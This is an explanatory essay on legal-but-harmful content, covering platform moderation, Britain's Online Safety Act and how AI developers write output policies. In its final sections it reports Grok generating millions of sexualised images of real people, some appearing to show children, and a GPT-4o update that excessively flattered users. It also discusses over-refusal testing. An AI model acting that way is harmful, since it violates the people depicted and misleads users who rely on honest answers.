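# "Lawful but awful": legal-but-harmful content and the limits of legal compliance for AI

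## What counts as lawful but awful, and how to sort it

"Lawful but awful" describes content or conduct that is legal where it occurs but that many people judge seriously harmful. The phrase is common in trust and safety, the work of writing and enforcing an online company's rules on what users may post or do. Common examples are posts that promote eating disorders, abuse that falls just short of a crime, much hate speech, false health claims, and graphic violence. British legislators called it "legal but harmful" when they proposed duties on online services, and in November 2022 they dropped the duties that concerned adults. AI developers face the same category when they decide which lawful requests a model should refuse.

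There is no fixed list of lawful but awful content, because the law differs between countries and changes over time, and because people disagree about harm. The Center for News, Technology & Innovation's *Addressing “Lawful but Awful” Content* (2026), a primer for policymakers, acknowledges that harmful content has no universal definition and that there is little agreement on when harm justifies intervention. In one of its examples, licensed Rwandan radio stations called Tutsis "cockroaches" in the years before the 1994 genocide. The broadcasts were legal and, according to the primer, helped make the killing socially acceptable.

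### Where the phrase came from

American police chiefs were using the phrase "lawful but awful" by early 2016. Governing's *How Police Chiefs Plan to Avoid 'Lawful But Awful' Shootings* reported that Chuck Wexler, who ran the Police Executive Research Forum, a Washington body that advises police departments, applied it to fatal shootings that officers could defend in law but might have avoided. Under *Graham v. Connor*, a 1989 Supreme Court case, force is lawful if the officer's perception of danger was objectively reasonable, even if it was mistaken. Wexler thought that threshold very low and wanted departments to hold officers to a higher one. Milwaukee's chief, Edward Flynn, had already done so. A Milwaukee officer had shot a man with a mental illness who was attacking him with a nightstick. The department found the shooting justified, but Flynn fired the officer because he had broken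 policy earlier in the encounter and so brought the danger on himself. By 2020, in the Police Executive Research Forum's *Refining the Role of Less-Lethal Technologies*, Wexler was treating the phrase as an established name.

Daphne Keller, a Stanford scholar of platform regulation and former Google lawyer, applied the phrase "lawful but awful" to online speech in a September 2020 Techdirt article, *If Lawmakers Don't Like Platforms' Speech Rules, Here's What They Can Do*. She put it in quotation marks and gave no source. The phrase may have come from policing, since the dates fit and in both fields the law sets a low minimum and an institution must decide whether to demand more of its people. But the rhyme is easy enough that two professions could have come up with it independently.

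Keller's 2022 essay *Lawful but Awful*, in the University of Chicago Law Review, responded to Elon Musk's proposed purchase of Twitter. Keller favoured giving control over legal speech to internet users rather than to platforms or governments.

### Why the law stops short of harm

Free-speech guarantees are the most obvious reason. In the United States, the First Amendment protects much speech that most people find repellent. Keller, in *What Online Content Are We Regulating*, cites picketers near a soldier's funeral whose signs read "Thank God for IEDs", and the Technology Liberation Front, a policy blog, adds rulings that protect lies about military honours and videos of animal cruelty. Legislators cannot get around the First Amendment by ordering companies to demote a post instead of deleting it, because, as Keller noted in Techdirt, the Supreme Court has held that laws burdening speech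 and laws banning it differ only in degree.

Article 10 of the European Convention on Human Rights protects expression but allows restrictions that the law prescribes, that serve a listed aim such as public safety, health or the rights of others, and that are "necessary in a democratic society". In *Handyside v. United Kingdom* (1976), the European Court of Human Rights extended the protection to ideas that "offend, shock or disturb". A European legislature can therefore ban more speech than an American one, but it has to justify each ban on grounds other than offence alone.

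Vagueness is a separate obstacle, because a criminal statute must make clear in advance what it forbids, and the word "harmful" does not. *Regulated Democracy and Regulated Speech* (Keller, 2025) describes a 2021 US bill that would have stripped platforms of their immunity for "medical misinformation" and let the Secretary of Health and Human Services define the term. When Keller wrote, the Secretary was Robert F. Kennedy Jr. Most medical misinformation is also lawful, so removing the immunity would have created little new liability and mainly made weak lawsuits more expensive for platforms to defend.

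The Kennedy example is also an argument based on distrust of the state, and more recent events provide others. After the killing of the conservative activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025, Attorney General Pam Bondi warned that the Justice Department would pursue people for "hate speech". Reason (2026) reports that the columnist Wilmer Leon agreed that hate speech differed from free speech, but applied the distinction to Kirk himself, arguing that Kirk's remarks about Martin Luther King had crossed the line.

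Enforcement also produces errors, and the best evidence of this comes from copyright. *Facts and Where to Find Them*, by Keller and Leerssen, summarises a study by Urban, Karaganis and Schofield of removal requests sent to Google. Google received more than 108 million requests for web search in six months. The researchers found questionable legal claims in 28 percent of their sample and plain mistakes in 4.2 percent. Users seldom object to removals. Film-industry figures for 2013 showed 8 objections against some 25 million reported web addresses. Critics disputed how the study classified requests. Still, copyright law is comparatively well defined, so a duty to remove "harmful" posts would probably produce more errors.

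### A sorting procedure

Since people will not agree on the right outcome for every post, they need an order in which to ask the questions.

1. Which jurisdiction applies? The speaker, the reader and the company may be in three countries, and the date matters as well as the place.
2. Does a statute or a civil claim reach the item? Civil claims include defamation, invasion of privacy and harassment. If one succeeds, the item is unlawful there and leaves the category.
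3. What harm does it do, to whom, and on what evidence? The person harmed may be the reader, someone whom the post targets, or a third party who never sees it. Disgust is not evidence of injury.
4. Who should decide? The state is the right judge only where the harm is grave and a legislature can define it narrowly. A company can act faster and weigh context. The user can judge best where the main cost is having to see the thing.

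The next step is to choose a response, which could be removal, lower visibility, a warning, an age limit, a filter the user controls, or nothing. The sensible default is the mildest response that deals with the harm identified. *Coming to terms with the messy spectrum of online speech*, from Block Party, a company that makes anti-harassment tools, proposes a similar division of labour in which lawmakers set clear legal limits, platforms ban some lawful content and reduce the visibility of more, and users may opt out of that reduction. Lower visibility can take several forms. A demoted post might disappear from followers' feeds but stay on its author's profile, or disappear from both but still appear in search results.

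The first example is a post that denies the Holocaust. In Germany, section 130 of the Criminal Code makes public denial a crime when it is likely to disturb the peace, so the second question settles the matter and a company must remove the post there. In the United States, the First Amendment protects the same words. The post harms survivors, Jews generally, and public knowledge, and an American company has to decide for itself whether to remove it. Facebook allowed such posts until October 2020 and then banned them. A company may also apply one country's law worldwide. The OpenNet Initiative's *Policing Content in the Quasi-Public Sphere* recounts that Yahoo removed all items related to Nazism worldwide after court cases over Nazi memorabilia.

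The legal status of pro-anorexia posts is less stable. Adults can generally publish and read them lawfully in the United States and Britain, but Britain's Online Safety Act of 2023 requires services to keep them from children. A later British change, which the New Law Journal reported shortly before it took effect, added a duty to prevent encouragement of serious self-harm, so a post urging a particular reader to stop eating might now be unlawful in a bad enough case. The readers at risk are those already ill or close to it. Keller lists pro-anorexia videos among the things few users want to see, but that is evidence about taste, and removal needs evidence that exposure makes people worse. Where that evidence is thin, setting an age limit, keeping the posts out of algorithmic recommendations and linking to help are easier to defend than deleting them all, which would also remove posts from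 people describing their own recovery.

The Christchurch gunman's March 2019 livestream was lawful to share in the United States. New Zealand's chief censor classified it as objectionable within days, which made sharing it there a crime. The video harms the victims' families and, through imitation, possible future victims, so a filter for viewers who don't want to see it would not protect them. Facebook removed the video under its own rules. By the company's figures, cited in Keller and Leerssen, it blocked 1.2 million copies at upload in the first 24 hours and removed about 300,000 more after users had posted them. But graphic violence alone cannot be the test for removal. Footage of the death of Neda Agha-Soltan, a bystander at the 2009 Iranian protests, became famous through YouTube and was evidence of what the state had done. A warning and an age limit suit that video far better than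 removal.

Whether it is lawful to claim that covid-19 vaccines are a hoax depends largely on who makes the claim and where. A seller who uses it to market a false cure may be committing fraud or breaking consumer law. A relative who repeats it in a comment is doing nothing unlawful in the United States, but in Singapore a minister could order a correction under the 2019 "fake news" law. People who never read the comment may catch the disease from someone who believed it, but the harm is spread across many people and any one comment contributes little. Adding a label and reducing the comment's visibility seem about right. Removing it would also require someone to be sure of the science at the time.

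Abuse below the criminal threshold is hardest to recognize when a reviewer sees one message at a time, because each may look rude but lawful. Keller's example is female journalists who face barrages of threats of rape and violence that are not quite illegal. English law treats a course of harassing conduct by one person, or by people acting together, as both a crime and a civil wrong, but strangers who each write once may escape it. The harm comes from the volume of messages, and the journalist may stop writing online as a result, which is itself a loss of speech. Only the company can see the whole pattern in these cases, and it should act against the accounts as well as the messages.

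### How companies apply their own rules

In practice, company rules settle most of these cases. Keller and Leerssen found that these rules often prohibit a wide range of lawful speech. Some of the reasons are moral, and many are commercial, since few people or advertisers want to be near spam, pornography or harassment. Others are defensive, because a company that bans more than the law does can skip difficult legal judgments and avoid disputes with governments.

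Germany's Network Enforcement Act of 2017, which the EU's Digital Services Act has since largely displaced, gave large networks 24 hours to remove clearly illegal posts and made them publish reports, which provide rare data on removals. In the second half of 2018, YouTube received complaints about more than 250,000 items and removed 54,644, more than 10,000 of them under German law and the rest under its own guidelines. Facebook counted only 1,048 items under the Act in the same months, while it removed millions under its guidelines. The German authorities fined Facebook €2 million for incomplete reporting, because nobody could tell how many of the guideline complaints had concerned unlawful posts. No one can say exactly how far private rules exceed the law, because a company that checks its own rules first never has to find out whether a post was legal.

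The same paper describes enforcement as often erratic. Leaked Facebook manuals classified "Someone should shoot Trump" as a credible threat but not "Let's beat up fat kids". A review of commercial text filters found them accurate 70 to 80 percent of the time, and worse on jokes and sarcasm. At a conference in Washington, organisers asked the audience to rule on a series of hard cases, and even that fairly uniform group could not agree. The Center for News, Technology & Innovation adds that Meta's automated systems acted against Arabic content at a lower confidence threshold than Hebrew content. These examples are persuasive evidence of a pattern, but they don't provide an error rate, because outsiders seldom see the posts that companies remove and so cannot check the decisions in bulk.

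### Company rules or user control

One argument for leaving the decision with companies is that users want moderation. Keller argued in Techdirt that a law making Facebook or YouTube carry every lawful post would drive away readers, advertisers and some speakers. Companies sometimes silence one aggressive user so that another can speak. They also have the right to make these decisions under American law. As Keller recounts, a majority of the Supreme Court has written that legislators may not override Facebook's editorial choices about its newsfeed.

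But a few firms have power over public debate, and governments can use that power. Meta expanded its rules against covid disinformation under President Biden, then loosened its speech rules after Donald Trump's re-election. Mark Zuckerberg blamed the earlier position on bullying by officials. Keller sees both changes as examples of companies acting as proxies for the state.

Keller's preferred answer is "middleware", third-party services that filter, rank or label a platform's content by rules the user has chosen. In Reimagining the Internet's *Lawful But Awful and the Future of Social Media with Daphne Keller*, she distinguishes two designs. In a federated network, there is no central controller, and each user or server sets its own preferences. In a hub-and-spoke design, YouTube or Facebook keeps its store of posts but must open it to outside curators, so a user could pick a child-friendly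 Facebook from Disney or add a fact-checker from a trusted newspaper. Keller thinks middleware would survive the First Amendment because the state writes no speech rules in either design. People could also still see what others would hide. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Innovation Could Advance Free Expression Online* (2022) quotes her 2022 essay as saying that users may choose "the firehose of lawful-but-awful garbage" if they want it.

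*The Future of Platform Power* (Keller, 2021) describes the obstacles to having outside firms curate platform content. These firms would have to process enormous volumes of data remotely, and someone would have to pay them. Curation is also expensive. Facebook employs tens of thousands of moderators working in dozens of languages. An earlier scheme, the Internet Content Rating Association, failed in the early 2000s because the independent curators it relied on never emerged. A shared database of facts about posts would reduce the cost, but it might also spread the big platforms' judgments to everyone.

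Privacy may be the worst difficulty. A user can share her own feed with middleware, but much of its content belongs to her friends. Middleware that can't see posts friends share privately could miss content from over 80 percent of Facebook users. Giving it access, however, would resemble the arrangement behind the Cambridge Analytica scandal of 2018, in which an outside firm obtained the data of people who had never dealt with it. The International Center for Law & Economics raised the same privacy objection to a Missouri rule on user-chosen moderators, and added that every new firm with access is another place where a breach could happen.

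Other scholars doubt the aim itself. Several critics replied to Francis Fukuyama, the Stanford political scientist who proposed middleware, that it would not stem toxic content and might in some ways make matters worse. A companion essay, also titled *The Future of Platform Power*, acknowledges these objections. *Improving Social Media with Middleware* (Zuckerman and Brickman, 2024) makes the more modest claim that middleware could complement regulation and the platforms' own reforms. Monteiro (2026) proposes strengthening users' collective power instead of relying on each person's settings, as middleware does.

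How well user control works depends on who is harmed. It works well for a reader who would rather not see gore or slurs and who loses nothing if a stranger sees them. It does little for the journalist under attack, who can mute the threats but cannot stop others from reading them and joining in. It does nothing for the Christchurch families. The pro-anorexia post is a harder problem still, because the reader most at risk may be the one who switches the filter off. Someone other than the user has to decide that case, and if companies decide it badly, only the legislature is left to do it.

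## Deciding whether the law should impose duties: Britain's Online Safety Act

British governments tried to take some of these decisions away from companies. Between 2019 and 2022 they planned to impose legal duties on the largest online services concerning lawful content that harms adults, then dropped the plan before the duties took effect. Nobody can measure what the duties would have done, but the drafts are detailed enough to settle part of the dispute over them.

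### From White Paper to Act

The plan began with the Online Harms White Paper of April 2019. Jeremy Wright, then Secretary of State, later recalled his part in it to the Communications and Digital Committee (*Uncorrected oral evidence*, 2026). The White Paper proposed a statutory duty of care towards users, which a regulator would enforce. It covered crimes as well as "harms with a less clear definition", such as cyberbullying and the advocacy of self-harm. In December 2020 the government chose Ofcom, the broadcasting and telecoms regulator, to enforce the duty, and decided that only the biggest services would have duties about lawful content that could harm adults.

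A draft Bill followed in May 2021. According to Taylor Wessing's *Online Safety Bill illegal and harmful content and safety duties* (2021), the Secretary of State would designate "priority" kinds of content harmful to adults, which the government suggested might include abuse short of a crime and content about eating disorders, self-harm and suicide. Services would then specify in their terms how they dealt with this content. By Carnegie UK's reading in *How is legal but harmful defined and addressed?*, companies would set their own level of tolerance. In December 2021, a joint parliamentary committee examining the draft recommended deleting the clause on content harmful to adults and tying the duties to harms that existing law recognised.

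The government still kept the adult duties in the Bill that Nadine Dorries, the Culture Secretary, introduced on 17 March 2022. The Bill stalled that summer when Boris Johnson's government fell, and on 28 November 2022 Dorries's successor, Michelle Donelan, announced that the government would remove them. The rest of the Bill became the Online Safety Act on 26 October 2023 (Woodhouse, 2026, *The Online Safety Act*, House of Commons Library briefing).

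### What the adult duties required

Clauses 12 to 14 of the UK Parliament's *Online Safety Bill* contained the adult duties, which applied only to the largest services, called "Category 1". Under clause 12, a service had to assess how likely adults were to encounter each kind of priority content, how much harm it did and to whom, and how the service's algorithms and other features affected the risk. It had to repeat the assessment before significantly changing its design.

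Clause 13 required the service to summarise those findings in its terms and explain its response. For each kind of content, the service had to specify which of four treatments it applied: taking it down, restricting access to it, limiting its recommendation, or recommending and promoting it. The service had to apply these terms consistently. If it found harmful content that the minister had not designated, it had to tell Ofcom what kind and how much. Clause 14 added optional tools for adults that would filter priority content, warn about it, or screen out users who had not verified their identity.

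The threshold was fairly high. Apart from the designated kinds, content counted as harmful only if it posed "a material risk of significant harm", physical or psychological, "to an appreciable number of adults". In a July statement, Dorries (2022) listed the kinds she expected to designate: abuse and harassment, intimate images shared without consent, content promoting self-harm or eating disorders, legal content about suicide, and demonstrably false health claims, such as advice to drink bleach to cure cancer.

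The Bill did not compel companies to remove legal but harmful content, though many people believed it did. Reuters' *UK ditches ban on 'legal but harmful' online content* (2022), for example, reported that Britain would no longer force companies to take such content down. Clause 13 allowed a service even to promote priority content if it disclosed this in its terms. Woods, Perrin and Walsh (2022), in *Online Safety Bill and the “harmful but legal” debate*, compared the clause to a "buyer beware" notice and pointed to a July 2022 government amendment confirming that a platform could choose to do nothing. They were hardly neutral, since they wrote for Carnegie UK, a foundation whose work on a duty of care had helped shape the policy. But opponents of the Bill read it the same way. The Conservative MP David Davis, for example, granted in the Spectator that it imposed no outright bans.

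### The argument over incentives

The better argument against the duties was Davis's worry about subtler pressure. Once a minister had labelled a kind of speech harmful, a service would have to publish its own findings about that speech and then declare publicly that it allowed it. Few companies would want to do that. A company that promised to remove the content instead would face fines from Ofcom if it removed too little. Deleting doubtful posts would therefore be safer, as it has been under copyright law, where the rules are clearer.

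Woods and colleagues answered this objection by pointing out that the Bill obliged every service to have regard to freedom of expression, and Category 1 services to assess how their safety measures affected it. They also noted that television and radio operate under much tighter rules on the same material. These are good points about the text, but they don't remove the commercial incentive, and nobody knows how large it is.

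The closest evidence comes from the duties protecting children, which took effect in July 2025. Irandoost and Parry, in *Unintended consequences of the Online Safety Act for lawful participation*, cite cases that BBC Verify found soon afterwards. X restricted a video of a man searching rubble in Gaza for his family, although it showed no bodies. It also restricted footage of a parliamentary speech about grooming gangs that anyone could watch on Parliament's site. X lifted the warning on the Gaza video after the BBC called. Although a few examples can't establish an error rate, and the child duties are mandatory where the adult ones left a choice, these cases make it reasonable to expect over-restriction.

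The other main objection was to ministers' power to designate lawful speech as harmful. In July 2022 nine senior Conservatives wrote to Dorries. CARE's *Senior Tories warn over Online Safety Bill* (2022) names four of them, including Davis, and quotes their refusal to support a "two-tier system" in which people might not say online what they could lawfully say offline. They also warned that a later government could widen the list to cover content it disliked. Index on Censorship's *The Online Safety Bill must be completely overhauled* (2022) also made the two-tier argument. Parliament had to approve each designation, as defenders could point out, but this was a modest check because a government with a majority seldom loses such votes and Parliament cannot amend regulations of this kind.

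Supporters' first argument for the duties was transparency. Nobody outside a company knows how much self-harm content it carries, or how often its algorithm recommends that content, unless the company has to find out and publish the figures. Carnegie UK complained that the government dropped the adult risk assessment without giving any reason, and I can't find a free-speech argument against the assessment either.

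 Publishing such figures requires no ruling on any single post.

Their second concern was vulnerable adults. Carnegie UK quotes Julie Bentley, chief executive of the suicide-prevention charity Samaritans, who argued that people in crisis cannot make safe choices for themselves and need the content kept out of reach. Donelan (2022) had already argued in *2022 Statement on the Online Safety Bill* that it was wrong to censor online what people may legally say in person, and that adults should choose for themselves.

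Both sides had trouble with the fact that a platform could comply by doing nothing. This meant the duties censored nobody, but they also did not give Bentley the restriction she wanted. They would have protected people in crisis only if publicity and Ofcom's attention pushed companies to act, the pressure Davis feared. The risk assessment is easier to defend than the ministerial list because it would have been useful even if companies removed no extra posts.

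The European Union kept a duty of this sort. Under Article 34 of its Digital Services Act of 2022, platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must assess the "systemic risks" of their services each year. These risks include illegal content, as well as effects that lawful posts can have on elections, public health, children and users' mental well-being. Article 35 requires reasonable and proportionate measures against the risks, and the European Commission can fine a company up to 6 percent of its worldwide turnover. The Act does not order platforms to remove lawful content, but it is stricter than clause 13 because a platform cannot comply by announcing that it will do nothing. Ministers do not list harmful kinds of speech, but companies have to guess how much mitigation will satisfy the Commission. The Act also gives approved researchers access to data,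 a provision that Brookings' *U.K. government purges “legal but harmful” provisions* found missing from the British Bill.

### Where each part of the category went

Under Donelan's replacement, which she called the "triple shield", services would remove illegal content, enforce their own terms, and give adults filtering tools. The duties to protect children stayed. Britain's old "legal but harmful" category is therefore now spread across four parts of the Act.

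| Part | Sections of the Act | Main requirement | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| New crimes | 179–188 | Among others, bans on encouraging serious self-harm (184) and sharing intimate images without consent (188) | In force |
| Children | 11–13, 60–62 | Keep children from pornography and from content promoting suicide, self-harm or eating disorders; protect them from bullying and violent content | In force since July 2025 |
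| A service's own terms | 71–72 | Category 1 services act against lawful posts only as their terms provide, and enforce those terms consistently | Awaiting final Ofcom guidance |
| Tools for adults | 14–16 | Category 1 services offer filters or warnings for listed kinds of lawful content | Awaiting a final Ofcom code |

The government also dropped a planned crime of sending messages intended to cause serious distress. False health claims had been on Dorries's list, but Parliament left them off the list of content covered by the adult tools, so each company's terms now mostly determine how it treats a vaccine hoax. Section 179 makes it a crime to send a message the sender knows to be false, with intent to cause real harm, but it doesn't cover a relative who passes on the hoax believing it to be true.

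The UK government's press release of 28 November 2022, *New protections for children and free speech added to internet laws*, promised that the Bill would stop defining types of legal content that companies must address. Brookings rightly called this misleading, because section 16 lists content that encourages suicide, self-harm or eating disorders, along with abuse and incitement to hatred based on characteristics such as race, religion, sex or disability. Parliament wrote this list into the statute instead of leaving it to a minister, as the earlier Bill had done.

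Enforcing companies' own terms might lead to more removal of lawful speech than clause 13 would have. The UK government's *Overview of expected impact of changes to the Online Safety Bill* predicted extra enforcement costs, because the new duty covers everything a service restricts, while the old one covered only a defined list. According to Inforrm's *The Online Safety Bill*, the civil-liberties group Big Brother Watch objected to the state enforcing private terms at all. Carnegie UK feared the change would instead lead to less removal, because the law sets no minimum terms for adults and a company could delete the promises that were hardest to keep. Brookings warned that a company facing a new form of abuse also has to amend its terms before it can act.

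Carnegie UK wanted the adult tools switched on by default because someone in crisis may be unable to find them. Parliament did not go that far, but section 15 requires services to offer registered adults an early choice about each setting. Section 14 brings back a narrower assessment of how likely adults are to encounter the listed content.

### One post under the Bill and the Act

Suppose an adult posts a picture of a self-inflicted wound on a large social network, with a caption calling it beautiful.

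Under the 2022 Bill, this post would have been priority content. Dorries told MPs, in Hansard's *Online Safety Bill*, that she would list encouragement of self-harm under "legal but harmful". The network would have had to assess the risk to adults, state how it treated such posts and apply that treatment consistently. It could have left the picture up, but it would have had to give adults a filter or a warning and prevent children from seeing the post. Dorries proposed a lighter duty towards children for posts about recovery.

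Under the Act, the network must first decide whether the post is a crime. Under section 184, the sender must intend to encourage or assist serious self-harm, meaning injury on the scale of grievous bodily harm, but need not have a particular victim in mind. A caption that urges followers to copy a wound might meet this test, but one that only praises the wound probably would not. If the post is a crime, the network must do more than wait for complaints, because the government has since made self-harm content a priority offence, as Liz Kendall, then the minister responsible, told MPs (Westminster Brief, *Child protection online*).

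If the post is lawful, section 12 still requires the network to keep it from children. Whether adults can see it depends on the network's terms. If the terms forbid the post, sections 71 and 72 will require the network to enforce them. If the terms allow it, the network must leave it up, and adults can use the filter under section 15. An unwell adult who leaves the filter off will see the post, as the 2022 Bill would also have permitted.

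### What applies at the end of 2026

Adults cannot yet rely on the filtering duty. Ofcom first had to decide which services the duty covers. Its *Register of categorised services*, published in July 2026, puts eleven in Category 1, including TikTok, YouTube, X, Reddit and Roblox. Ofcom's *Consultation* (2026) on the draft code and guidance ran from 10 July to 2 October. The draft has eight measures on user tools, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Office of Communications opened consultation on Additional Duties Code of Practice*. Woodhouse expects full implementation by mid-2027, but it could take longer for some services because an appeal against registration suspends the extra duties.

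A service's size and features alone determine whether it is in Category 1. The lower of the category's two thresholds is 7 million monthly British users, so a small forum devoted to self-harm does not have to offer adults a filter. Ofcom's *FAQs* (2026) point out that such a forum must still deal with illegal content and must protect children if they are likely to use it.

Early results from the Act's child duties are disappointing. *Online safety laws has so far not helped protect children in UK* (William, 2026) reports Ofcom's finding that the duties had not significantly changed how many children suffer harm. Nine months is a short trial, and slow enforcement may explain part of the result. *Can the Online Safety Act be fixed?* (Smith, 2026) describes supporters who think Ofcom is too timid and critics who think the Act causes too much content to be removed.

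No minister appears to have proposed restoring the adult duties. This is a little surprising, since Labour has governed since 2024 and opposed their removal in 2022, when its culture spokesperson, Lucy Powell, called the change "a free pass to abusers". Labour's new measures concern children. In June 2026 the government announced a ban on social media for under-16s, and Lisa Nandy, the Culture Secretary, set out further steps for children in Hansard's *Online Safety* (2026). Section 214A of the Online Safety Act, added by the Children's Wellbeing and Schools Act 2026, lets ministers restrict children's access to online services through regulations (Reed Smith, *UK government gains a faster route to regulation on online safety*). When MPs debated repealing the Online Safety Act, the government defended it partly by saying that it does not stop adults from seeking out legal content.

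### How the Act reaches AI chatbots

Parliament wrote the Act for search engines and for services where users see each other's posts, so it covers chatbots only in part. If a user shares a chatbot's output on a social network, the network must treat it like any other post. The Act also covers sites where users build chatbot characters for others to talk to. Services that generate pornography must check users' ages. An AI tool that searches across many websites may count as a search service, according to a November 2024 Ofcom letter cited in Slaughter and May's *OSA categorisation*.

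The boundary of the search rules is awkward for ChatGPT, because they may cover one of its answers and not the next. Ofcom's register lists ChatGPT Search among the large search services, which have extra duties, but Ofcom says in a footnote that the listing is not a finding about the rest of the chatbot where its answers are not search content. The adult filtering duty does not apply even to the answers that are covered, because it binds only Category 1 services.

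In January 2026 Ofcom opened an investigation into X after users had Grok, its built-in chatbot, produce sexualised images of real people. Ofcom (2026) was still issuing updates on the case in October. The case exposed the gap in the Act's coverage of chatbots, and Keir Starmer, as prime minister, promised to close loopholes. His government planned to put all chatbot providers under the Act's duties on illegal content. Those duties would not cover a private reply telling an adult that self-harm is beautiful, if the reply is lawful, so the developer would decide whether its model should give it.

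## Writing an output policy for an AI model

An output policy is a developer's set of rules for what its AI model may produce, for whom and in what form. It resembles a platform's content rules, except that it covers answers the developer's own system writes rather than posts by users. That makes it harder for the developer to treat the answers as someone else's speech. In the United States, section 230 of the Communications Decency Act shields platforms from most claims over their users' posts, but it probably doesn't cover text that a company's own model wrote.

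Most exchanges with a model are also private, so no other reader can report a bad answer, and the developer has to look for mistakes itself. The harm usually falls on the person asking, or on someone that person later uses the answer against. The model also has to choose a response before there is any content to inspect, often without information about who is asking. A question about fasting may come from a nurse or from a teenager with anorexia. In the constitution it published for its model Claude in January 2026, Anthropic therefore asks Claude to imagine everyone who might plausibly send a message and to pick the response that would work best across all of them.

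The developer has one advantage over a moderator because its model can change the answer, whereas a moderator can hide or label a dangerous post but can't rewrite it.

### Four steps

The first step is to list what the law forbids in each country where people can use the model. Some items, such as sexual images of children, are illegal nearly everywhere. Others, such as Holocaust denial, are crimes in only some countries, and the developer must decide whether to apply those laws locally or worldwide. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* applies a worldwide standard for age, treating anyone under 18 as a child "regardless of jurisdiction".

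Next, the developer identifies the lawful categories that still need a rule, using the same questions about harm, victims and evidence that apply to a post. This list should be short and specific, because the model should answer everything that isn't on it. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), an earlier version of the company's public description of how its models should behave, forbids any refusal that the "chain of command" does not require. The chain of command ranks instructions from OpenAI, the business that builds on the model, and the user.

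The third step is to choose a response for each category. The table gives an example of a lawful request for each kind of response. Most of the examples come from the 2025 Spec, but the age example comes from GuardML's *OpenAI's Under-18 Principles*, a commentary on the company's rules for teenagers, and the customer example comes from Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes*.

| Response | Lawful request | OpenAI's treatment |
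|---|---|---|
| Answer | A business plan for a tobacco company | Help, with useful context and no moral judgement |
| Answer with care | How to use a chainsaw | Assume a beginner and put safety first |
| Answer in part | A sexually explicit story | Write the story without the explicit detail |
| Limit by age | Romantic role-play | Treat as higher-risk for under-18s |
| Limit by customer | Advanced life-sciences research | Offer a specialised model to approved organisations only |
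| Refuse | A letter exploiting a neighbour's insecurities to turn him against the mayor | Decline, and offer a letter that isn't aimed at him |

The 2025 Spec rules out asking users about their intent in order to decide whether to refuse. Someone with bad intentions can lie. But if a user volunteers a bad purpose, the model should take it into account when deciding. In one of OpenAI's examples, the model calculates the volume of a spherical bomb for a user who just asks, but refuses the same calculation to a user who says they want to buy enough explosives to build one. The formula is in school textbooks, so the refusal withholds very little, but OpenAI's reason for it is that helping would implicitly endorse the plan.

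The last step is to test whether the model gives answers that the policy forbids and whether it refuses requests it should answer, which is called over-refusal. The test set therefore needs both dangerous requests and harmless ones that look similar. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* describes building such a set, with models generating prompts and experts reviewing them.

Testing matters because a written policy does not guarantee the behaviour it describes. Anthropic uses its constitution to train Claude, but acknowledged in *Claude's new constitution* (2026) that Claude might not always live up to it. *SpecEval* (2025) tested 16 models from six developers against more than 100 statements in the developers' own published rules, and found gaps in compliance of up to 20 percent. AI models did the grading, so the exact figures depend on how they interpreted each rule. Some failures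 are obvious without careful measurement, as when an April 2025 update made OpenAI's GPT-4o flatter its users excessively, which OpenAI's own Spec prohibited.

### What the current documents require

Developers usually publish two kinds of document. A usage policy is part of the contract with customers and lists what they may not do. A model specification or constitution describes how the model should respond. The two can differ because a company can suspend a customer for a pattern of use, such as spam, that isn't visible in any single answer. OpenAI deals with spam mainly by monitoring accounts.

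On 29 October 2026, OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec around five values, introduced in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. One is minimising harm, which Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes as respecting firm safety boundaries and accounting for the "foreseeable consequences" of what a model does. This standard goes beyond the law, because a consequence can be foreseeable and serious without being illegal.

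The practical changes were smaller than the new structure suggests. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the two versions line by line and found the red lines unchanged and the chain of command essentially intact. One change bears on lawful harm. OpenAI's explanation of its highest-ranking rules, which neither customers nor users can override, now puts less weight on preventing physical harm and more on privacy and on avoiding "violating applicable laws". Mowshowitz disliked this change and also criticised many of the new examples for having obvious answers, which teach a model little about difficult cases. The examples worth including in a policy are those on which two careful reviewers would disagree.

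The new Spec also says that when a person is about to make a lawful mistake, the model may point out consequences the person has overlooked but should not act on its own guess about what the person really wants. OpenAI objects that a model that acts on such guesses "undermines human agency by substituting its own judgment".

Anthropic's usage policy is stricter on several lawful subjects. The current version took effect on 12 November 2026, according to *Anthropic API Usage Policy* by ConductAtlas, which tracks company terms. Obeying the law is one of the policy's fifteen universal standards, and the others prohibit much that is legal for adults in the United States and Britain, including all sexually explicit content, "false or misleading information related to medical, health, or science issues", and content that shames people for their size. The policy also bans using Claude to "promote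 or facilitate eating disorders", such as by requesting methods of restricting food.

By contrast, under Anthropic's constitution, Claude should weigh a person's welfare against their autonomy when a lawful activity endangers only them, and should generally favour autonomy. Claude can therefore help someone plan a solo climb, but Anthropic's policy bars customers from using it to plan a starvation diet. The difference is defensible if an eating disorder impairs the person's ability to choose, and Samaritans made the same argument about people in crisis during the British debate. It would help if Anthropic gave this reason in the policy.

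Google's prohibited-use policy of December 2024 also bans some lawful content. It prohibits hate speech, content that facilitates self-harm, and content made for pornography or sexual gratification, but allows exceptions for education, documentary, science and art, or where the public benefit outweighs the harm. The exceptions are sensible, but customers can't be sure in advance whether a project qualifies.

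At the start of 2026, xAI, the developer of Grok, had the most permissive policy of the four. The policy broadly left adults free to use the service as they liked if they obeyed the law, did no harm and respected the product's safeguards. It still had some rules of its own, including a ban on "depicting likenesses of persons in a pornographic manner", which Grok's outputs violated on a very large scale.

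### When the model produces too much

In late December 2025, users of X began asking Grok to undress people in photographs, and it often complied by showing them in bikinis, underwear or less. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample of 20,000 images that Grok had made about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children.

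Whether an image was lawful depended on what it showed and where the people involved were. Sexual images of children were illegal in both Britain and the United States. In England, sharing an intimate image of an adult without consent was already a crime, and an intimate image can include one of a person in underwear. Creating such an image without consent became a crime only in February 2026, after the scandal had begun. In the United States, the Take It Down Act of 2025 made it a federal crime to publish sexual deepfakes of identifiable adults, but only those showing nudity or sexual conduct, so a fake picture of a colleague in a bikini would generally not be covered.

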